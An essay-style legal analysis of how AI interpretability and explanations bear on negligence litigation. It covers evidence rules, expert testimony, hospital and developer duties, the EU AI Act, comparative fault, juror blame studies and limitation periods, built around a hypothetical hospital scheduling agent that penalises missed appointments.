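Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by autumn officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

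Shelving the rule would make little difference to most of the family's evidence. The family would present the agent's ranking as evidence of what the agent did, not as an opinion for the jury to believe, and the family's expert would testify in person under Rule 702. The rule would matter if the developer asked a second AI system to explain the ranking and sent an employee with no relevant expertise to read out the answer.

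Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would deal with that employee by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The rule currently covers only statements by people, and generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them as proof that it is true. Furman's committee thought hearsay a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine an AI system, but that is also a reason to keep such statements out. Bellin's proposal would leave the existing exceptions in place. The family could still use the agent's log to prove that staff had a warning, because hearsay law restricts a statement only when a party offers it to prove that what it says is true.

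### Explanations written by another AI

Lawyers are already using AI for work that experts used to do. In *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, Harris (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude three security videos of a fatal collision between a car and a pedestrian. Claude broke the footage down frame by frame and estimated the car's speed and stopping distance. The family's lawyers could similarly ask an AI agent to investigate the scheduling agent.

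Even a human expert may rely on AI, because researchers now use language models to describe neurons and latents. If a model labelled a latent "unreliable people", an expert who repeats the label is partly relying on that model's interpretation.

Courts have reacted badly when experts could not account for their use of AI. *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (Riper and Shah, 2025) describes two cases. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge tried a similar calculation on three computers and got three slightly different answers. In Minnesota, a federal court excluded an expert on misinformation because the declaration he had drafted with AI cited articles that did not exist. In November 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent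 about AI use* (So, 2026) reported a similar concern in Britain.

Disclosure alone would not make an AI's explanation reliable, and error rates for these tools are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the New York court system's rules on AI call for error rates that do not exist.

An expert can avoid part of the problem by treating the AI's report as a hypothesis to test. If an AI investigator attributes the scheduling agent's behaviour to missed appointments, the expert can delete them and rerun the agent, and the result doesn't depend on who thought of the test. Descriptions of ten thousand neurons are harder to check, but the expert could have people compare a random sample of 200 with the model's behaviour and tell the court how many were wrong. The expert should also keep the prompts, the version of the AI and every answer it gave, including those that attributed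 the behaviour to something else.

### How jurors might react to a picture of the model

Baker and Hobart warn that jurors may give AI evidence too much weight because it looks scientific, and an attribution graph could have this effect. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a judge can exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

Research on how people judge explanations suggests that irrelevant statements about the brain may mislead them more than brain images do. In 2008, McCabe and Castel found that readers thought an article about brain research was better reasoned if it included a brain image. Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, with almost 2,000 people in total, and reported in 2013 that the image had little or no effect. But Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that irrelevant statements about the brain made bad explanations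 more satisfying to people without expert knowledge. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with attribution graphs.

If the same is true of AI, judges should pay particular attention to the words experts use. A juror who hears that a feature for "unreliable people" became active might conclude that the agent had formed an opinion of the patient. The judge could require a neutral name, such as "feature 4112", and have the expert show the jury several passages that activate it, including any that have nothing to do with reliability.

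Jurors may also be better at judging an explanation if they can test it. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations that make an AI's output easier to check reduce people's overreliance on it. The family's expert could delete the missed appointments and let the jurors watch the score change. The developer's lawyer could then choose other entries to delete. This demonstration would be harder to misunderstand than a graph, provided that the expert also reported how often the result varied.

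### Experts appointed by the court

In France and Germany, the judge usually appoints the technical expert, although the parties can question the findings and submit their own reports. A neutral expert has less reason to choose the method that favours one side, and appointing one may avoid the expense of two rival investigations. But that one person's choice of settings could decide the case without anyone noticing. Mahale's circuits differed even though nobody had an interest in the result.

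English courts fall between the two systems. The parties normally choose their experts, whose first duty is to the court, but a judge can order both sides to share one. Because negligence cases rarely have a jury, an English judge is more likely to hear doubtful evidence and give it little weight than to exclude it.

American federal judges can also appoint experts under Rule 706, but seldom do. A judge in the hospital case could appoint two, give each a copy of the agent and the patient's file, and forbid them to discuss the case until both had reported. If both attributed the agent's decision to the missed appointments, the developer would find it hard to argue that the explanation depended on one analyst's choices.

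## Whether deployers and claimants must inspect too

A developer that can no longer dispute an explanation may try to use it against someone else. If deleting one entry from a file could expose the penalty for missed appointments, the developer's lawyers could ask why the hospital never tried it. They could also ask why the family waited three years to look into the agent.

The law treats these complaints differently. A hospital owes its patients a duty to take care with the tools it uses, and must pay damages if a breach of that duty harms them. A claimant owes nobody a duty to investigate, but may lose the right to sue by waiting too long. If the injured person had been using the AI product, as a driver or the user of a medical app does, the developer could also argue that they were careless about their own safety. Users owe nobody a duty to protect themselves, but such carelessness can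 reduce their damages. An explanation adds most to the hospital's duty, because the hospital can test the agent, question the developer and overrule a ranking.

### Checks before the agent goes into use

Early writing on AI and tort law mostly concerned driverless cars, where no human driver can be negligent, so claims shift to the manufacturer. Selbst (2020) pointed out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that most AI tools only advise a person, who can still be negligent. If courts blamed every error on the product, professionals could escape their duties by buying a more advanced computer.

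Selbst nevertheless doubts that current negligence law can hold users to account. People buy these tools to find patterns that humans miss, so a user often cannot tell a mistake from an insight. A nurse who sees a very sick man near the bottom of the list may assume that the agent has noticed something she hasn't. Selbst expects injured people to lose regularly, because errors will be statistically certain to occur in the technology and will no longer be the operator's fault. He thinks courts may be unable to adapt unless legislation at least requires AI to be interpretable and transparent.

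This is more persuasive about the nurse, who sees one ranking at a time, than about the hospital, which can compare thousands. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital owes patients its own duty of care, including a duty to keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate. Even without the model's parameters, the hospital could have tested the scheduling agent before adopting it by running 500 old patient files with and without the missed appointments and comparing the rankings. It also had its own patients' records and knew what cut-off it would use, which the developer might not have known.

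Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor apply a systems theory of safety to the AI supply chain in *Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025). In that theory, an accident is a failure to control how people, organisations and machines work together, so more than one organisation can be at fault for the same harm. The developer controls the training of the scheduling agent, while the hospital controls the files it supplies, the cut-off and the staff who review the list. On this approach, the hospital could be at fault for neglecting what it controlled, but not for failing to examine parameters that the developer kept secret.

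Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, makes a related distinction for English clinicians. Pre-deployment transparency is the information people need before they adopt a tool, such as its intended use, the source of its training data and its known limits. Post-deployment interpretability is what a doctor needs to understand a particular output. Individual doctors cannot assess a tool's statistics, so Berz would rely on regulators and on bodies such as NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. If NICE had recommended a tool and doctors had enough information about it, a doctor who didn't use it would have to explain why. Evidence that the tool worked badly for her patients would be enough, but unease alone would not.

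According to Berz, the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary. A hospital already working through such a list can also ask the developer which facts in a patient's file affect the ranking. If the developer refuses to answer, the hospital can run its own test or buy another product.

### Explanations on the doctor's screen

Berz argues that doctors should not have to follow an AI system's recommendation unless they can find out, in clinical terms, why the system made it. The screen might show the facts that most affected the result, how uncertain the result is and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data. A doctor who follows a tool that NICE has endorsed would normally be acting reasonably, but must still consider the tool's stated limits and the patient's circumstances.

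The weak point of this proposal is its choice of methods. Berz suggests that SHAP, saliency maps and similar techniques could give doctors the explanation they need, but Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP did little better than guessing when used to predict how a model would respond to a change. A doctor shown a chart that listed only heart function and age could accept a patient's ranking without learning that missed appointments had lowered it.

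Courts should therefore treat a worrying explanation differently from a reassuring one. If the screen lists missed appointments as the main reason for a heart patient's low priority, the doctor has good reason to check the ranking. The check takes a few minutes and does little harm if the explanation turns out to be wrong. Sensible medical reasons on the screen are much weaker grounds for leaving a patient with obvious signs of heart failure at the bottom of the ranking.

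Doctors may also see an explanation without understanding its significance. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance. An explanation such as "missed appointments" is easier to understand than a shaded X-ray, but the result is a reason not to assume that doctors who had an explanation could have used it to catch the error.

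### What the hospital should do with a warning

Suppose the developer had told the hospital, a month before the patient died, that missed appointments were lowering patients' scores. The hospital's most urgent task would have been to find everyone on the current list who had missed an appointment and have a doctor check their priority. This would have required no technical knowledge, and the hospital could have done it for its heart patients the same day.

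The hospital would then have to decide whether to keep using the agent. In the earlier example, the agent gave dangerously low rankings to 30 of every 1,000 heart patients who had not missed appointments and 90 of every 1,000 who had. Suppose the clerks it replaced made the same error with 50 of every 1,000 patients in each group, and 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 heart patients have missed appointments.

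| Who ranks the patients | Dangerously low rankings, no missed appointments | Dangerously low rankings, missed appointments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Agent | 270 | 90 | 360 |
| Agent, with clerks ranking patients who missed appointments | 270 | 50 | 320 |

A hospital that knew only the totals for the clerks and the agent would reasonably choose the agent. Berz objects to relying on totals like these, because a tool that helps most patients can put a minority at greater risk. With the explanation, the hospital can identify that minority and protect it without giving up the agent's benefits for everyone else. If a clerk's time costs $25 per patient, ranking the 1,000 patients by hand costs $25,000 and prevents 40 dangerous rankings, at $625 each. Under the Hand formula, the hospital would have very little excuse for doing nothing.

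The hospital would have to do less if the warning were vaguer. If an automatic audit produced a hundred alerts and only about one in twelve was correct, the hospital could not reasonably rebuild its schedule for each one. It could start with the alerts that concerned urgent patients and test them by editing files and rerunning the agent. If it lacked the staff for this, it could ask the developer for the results.

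The hospital may also have to tell patients about problems it finds. English doctors must disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. Berz argues that these can include a tool's known tendency to perform worse for a group the patient belongs to, but not the mere possibility that it might. That distinction is sensible because doctors cannot list every unknown, but it means a hospital that tests the agent may have to disclose a problem that a less careful hospital never discovers. Courts can limit the less careful hospital's advantage by asking whether a reasonable hospital would have run the test.

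### Whether warning the hospital protects the developer

The developer might argue that its responsibility ended once it had warned the hospital. American courts accept a similar argument for prescription drugs. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer usually satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor instead of each patient, because the doctor can weigh the danger against the patient's needs.

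That reasoning depends on an intermediary who can understand the warning and act on it. A hospital could do little with the warning "This system may rely on irrelevant information," but it could act on "This system lowers the priority of patients who have missed appointments, so check those patients by hand." Interpretability research lets developers write specific warnings like the second, so a developer that had the specific information would find it harder to defend a vague warning.

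A court might not apply the rule to a scheduling agent, because no doctor prescribes one. California has a broader rule for suppliers of dangerous products. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the state's Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people at risk, but only if the supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to do so. A developer that knew the hospital had no technical staff could not easily meet that condition.

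The warning also has to reach people who can act on it. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate using a surgical robot that the manufacturer had sold to the hospital. Washington's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, because the hospital owned the robot and decided who could use it. In the scheduling case, the warning would have to reach both the administrator who controls the agent's settings and the doctors who review the list, because telling one of them might not inform the others.

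Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a manufacturer generally cannot rely on a warning, even a clear one, if it could reasonably have made the product safer. If the developer could have removed the penalty with a simple update, it should not have left every hospital to work around it.

### The AI Act's rules on oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act requires some of these precautions for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The developer's instructions must also, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for particular groups of people (springlex). Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, taking account of the available interpretation tools, and to override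 it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Deployers have their own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant to the system's purpose. A hospital that sent years of attendance records to a system for ranking surgical urgency might have trouble showing that it had made sure the records were relevant.

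A deployer must suspend its use of a system and inform the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. In the hospital example, suspending the agent completely would increase the number of dangerous rankings from 360 to 500. Suspending it only for patients who had missed appointments would be safer, but the article does not explicitly allow partial suspension.

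None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

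The hospital might not know which date applies. Emergency triage systems may count as medical devices under draft European Commission guidelines, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. An agent that schedules operations resembles a triage system when it decides who needs surgery first, but is more like office software when it allocates rooms.

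The 2026 amendments also weakened deployers' duty to train staff. Deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support the development of that knowledge, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The regulation also lets deployers use sensitive personal data to check for bias, under strict conditions, but expressly does not require them to check. A hospital could still be negligent for failing to run a simple test, because permission under one law does not determine what reasonable care requires under another.

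Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses an AI system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The right covers most Annex III systems. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a deployer could argue that the right has no practical effect until then.

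The cardiac patient's family may get little from Article 86. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. It also gives the right to an explanation to the person subject to the decision, and that patient has died. Even where the right applies, the explanation must cover the main elements of the decision, which a hospital might describe without examining the model.

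European data protection law already gives people a right to information about some fully automated decisions. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this older right may make Article 86 less important in practice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The European Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For the cardiac patient, that would mean telling him that he would have scored 70 without the missed appointments. A hospital can find this out by rerunning the agent, and a patient can understand it without training.

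### When the injured person used the tool

The cardiac patient never used the scheduling agent, so he had no chance to notice its mistake. Other people are hurt by AI products they operate themselves. If they were careless, most American states apply comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a share of the responsibility, and the judge reduces the claimant's damages by the claimant's share. The jury in the *Benavides* case divided responsibility similarly between Tesla and a driver, although the driver was not a claimant.

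A small share of fault can reduce a user's damages or defeat the claim entirely, depending on the jurisdiction. A user who lost $1 million and was 10% at fault would recover $900,000 in California. Most states would award the same amount, but would award nothing if the user's share were above a threshold of about half. In Virginia and a few other states that keep the contributory negligence rule, even 10% would normally defeat the claim. English courts reduce damages by whatever amount they consider fair.

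If an app tells a woman with chest pain to see a doctor on Monday and she has a heart attack the day before, the app's developer might argue that she should have read the explanation on the screen. Whether that argument is reasonable depends on what she saw and when.

| What the app showed | What she could have done | Likely effect on her damages |
|---|---|---|
| Before she relied on the advice: "This advice assumes you have no history of heart disease", which was wrong | Corrected the entry or called a doctor | Could reduce them |
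| Before she relied on the advice: a chart giving "cardiac history" a weight of −0.31 | Very little without training | Should not reduce them |
| After the heart attack: a clear statement that the advice had ignored her chest pain | Nothing | None |

Only the first explanation works as a warning, because it described a problem she could understand and correct in time. Even then, a jury might reasonably excuse a frightened person in pain for missing a line of small print. The other explanations might help an expert find out why the app failed, but they would not have helped her avoid the heart attack, so using them to reduce her damages would only shift blame to her.

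Explanations also create a risk of blaming people for facts about themselves. In the hospital case, the analysis identifies the patient's missed appointments, so the hospital's lawyers might tell the jury that he caused his own low score. But his carelessness should count only if he suffered the kind of harm that makes missing appointments careless. Missing an appointment is risky because an illness can get worse unnoticed, not because software might later lower the patient's score. The hospital would have a better argument if he had missed the appointment at which a doctor would have found that he needed urgent surgery.

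### Responsibility for people who can read explanations

There is a good argument for expecting some people to act on explanations. A hospital analyst or a radiologist may be the last person who can stop an error, and can often do it more easily than the developer. If they were never responsible for what an explanation showed them, they would have less reason to read it. It would also be odd to excuse a doctor for ignoring a clear warning from a computer when the law would blame her for ignoring the same warning from a nurse.

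Inspection is difficult because many people who receive explanations cannot interpret them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 others about two common explanation tools. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who used simple models to predict apartment prices. Participants who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

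Others understand an explanation but have no power to act on it. A clerk who approves 300 rankings a day, and whose manager measures his speed, cannot investigate each one. Negligence law can take account of this by judging people according to their role. A court can expect a radiologist to have the skill of a competent radiologist, and a hospital to give its staff the training and time they need to use the explanations it relies on. A patient with a doctorate in machine learning might have to take more notice of an attribution chart than other patients would, but that will rarely decide a case.

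### Experiments on blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" describes what can happen when the law ignores these limits. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and its makers. In one of her examples, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, a light on the control panel went out and the operators thought a valve had closed. The light going out meant only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, which had stuck open. An explanation that sounds right but does not match what a model computed can mislead its user in a similar way.

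The Tempe crash fits Elish's account well. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death but charged the test car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but she had not decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues suggest in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations could make the problem worse, because a patient who receives one may appear to control a system that he cannot change. Developers could use that impression to avoid responsibility. People might also blame the system itself if it seems able to give reasons. The paper recommends binding regulation to stop developers escaping responsibility in these ways. Its argument is philosophical, so it does not show how often people would shift blame for these reasons.

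Lima and two of the same colleagues later tested part of the idea in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), three studies in which a total of 1,153 people judged cases where AI systems caused harm. Whether a system could explain itself made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. This is some evidence against the stronger version of the 2022 argument. However, people reading short stories may react differently from jurors who hear a lawyer argue that the user had the explanation in front of them.

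Mock-jury research on radiologists suggests that jurors care a great deal about the AI output a professional received. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had detected the problem.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
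|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the problem, but were little more lenient when the AI had missed it too. The small differences between the first two rows could have been due to chance. In the brain bleed case, when the AI had found the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% if participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell from 50% to 34% if participants learned that only 1% of its negative findings were wrong.

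The study tested AI findings, not explanations of them, but a hospital should expect a similar reaction if its screen showed "missed appointments" beside the name of the patient who died. The hospital should therefore keep records of how often such alerts were wrong. If eleven of twelve were false alarms, jurors who knew that might judge the staff less harshly. The family could reply that checking an alert took only a few minutes.

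In an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) varied whether an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment and whether the doctor followed it. Participants judged doctors who accepted a recommendation for standard care less harshly than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not give doctors similar protection. Jurors might therefore judge someone who relied sensibly on AI less harshly than many doctors fear, although a written vignette leaves out much of a trial, including the jury's deliberations.

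### When the time limit starts to run

Claimants have a limited time to sue. In many American states, that period starts when they know, or reasonably should know, that they have been injured and what probably caused the injury. This discovery rule protects people who could not have known earlier, but it rarely lets them wait for proof.

In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran lost some of his hearing after a government hospital treated his infected leg with the antibiotic neomycin. In 1969 he learned that the drug was probably responsible. Two years later, another doctor told him that the treatment had been careless. The Supreme Court held that the two-year period for filing his claim had started in 1969, because he could have asked other doctors for advice once he knew the probable cause of his hearing loss. Under this rule, the cardiac patient's family should not wait for a circuit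 diagram, because they knew from the beginning that he had died while waiting for surgery and had enough reason to ask the hospital why.

The family might have more time to sue the developer if nobody told them that AI was involved. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), a woman suffered complications after a stomach operation and sued her surgeon. He later testified that a surgical stapler might have malfunctioned. California's Supreme Court held that her time to sue the stapler's manufacturer would start only once a reasonable investigation would have given her reason to suspect the product, even if she had suspected the surgeon earlier. If the family asked sensible questions about the delay and the hospital never mentioned the agent, the same reasoning would help them.

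Better explanations could shorten this extra time. If hospitals could tell a family within a week what had lowered a patient's score, courts might expect the family to ask. But a reasonable family would not commission an explanation that required the model's parameters and a €150,000 analysis just to find out whether it might have a claim.

English legislation deals with expert evidence more directly. Claimants usually have three years to sue, counted from the injury or from when they knew or should have known that it was significant, that the defendant's conduct may have caused it, and who the defendant was. The law treats them as knowing facts that an expert could have told them if it was reasonable to consult one. But if they took all reasonable steps to get expert advice, it does not treat them as knowing facts that only an expert could discover. If the family hired a competent analyst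 who overlooked the penalty for missed appointments, the three years should not start running because a better analyst would have found it.

Claimants who strongly suspect the cause are in a worse position. In *AB v Ministry of Defence* (2012), veterans blamed illnesses on radiation from British nuclear tests in the 1950s and argued that they could not have known the cause until new scientific evidence became available. The UK Supreme Court rejected this by four votes to three, holding that a reasonable belief could be enough to start the three-year limitation period. A family already convinced that the agent was to blame could not get another three years when researchers published a better interpretability method, though English judges can allow a late injury claim if it is fair.

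The EU's new product liability directive is more generous to claimants. Its three-year limit for bringing a claim begins when the claimant knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The family might know about the death and the developer for years before it had reason to think the agent was defective. The final deadline is usually ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

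An explanation that helps someone to sue can also start the limitation period for their claim. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published by Austria's social affairs ministry, describes explanations as often necessary for claiming compensation. The consumer organisation BEUC wants them to be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively, according to *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). But if a hospital wrote to a patient that missed appointments had delayed his surgery, he could not claim years later that he did not know why he had waited.

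The opposite problem arises if the explanation is wrong. Suppose the agent blamed a shortage of operating rooms, and the hospital passed that explanation on to the family. The family might reasonably accept it and stop asking questions. Many courts would allow extra time to sue if the hospital had deliberately hidden the truth, but the hospital might have believed the explanation. A court could still hold that the family had no reason to investigate further until something cast doubt on it. Otherwise, families would have to distrust every explanation they received, and an unfaithful one could protect the defendant that supplied it.

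Evidence can disappear before the time limit for suing expires. Article 26 will require deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that treated six months as enough could delete the only record of a patient's score two and a half years before his family had to sue. Berz argues that English courts can already draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled, so that party does not necessarily benefit from opacity. But such an inference is a poor substitute for rerunning the file. The family should ask the hospital in writing to keep the file and the log as soon as it suspects that the delay was avoidable, even if it has not decided whether to sue.
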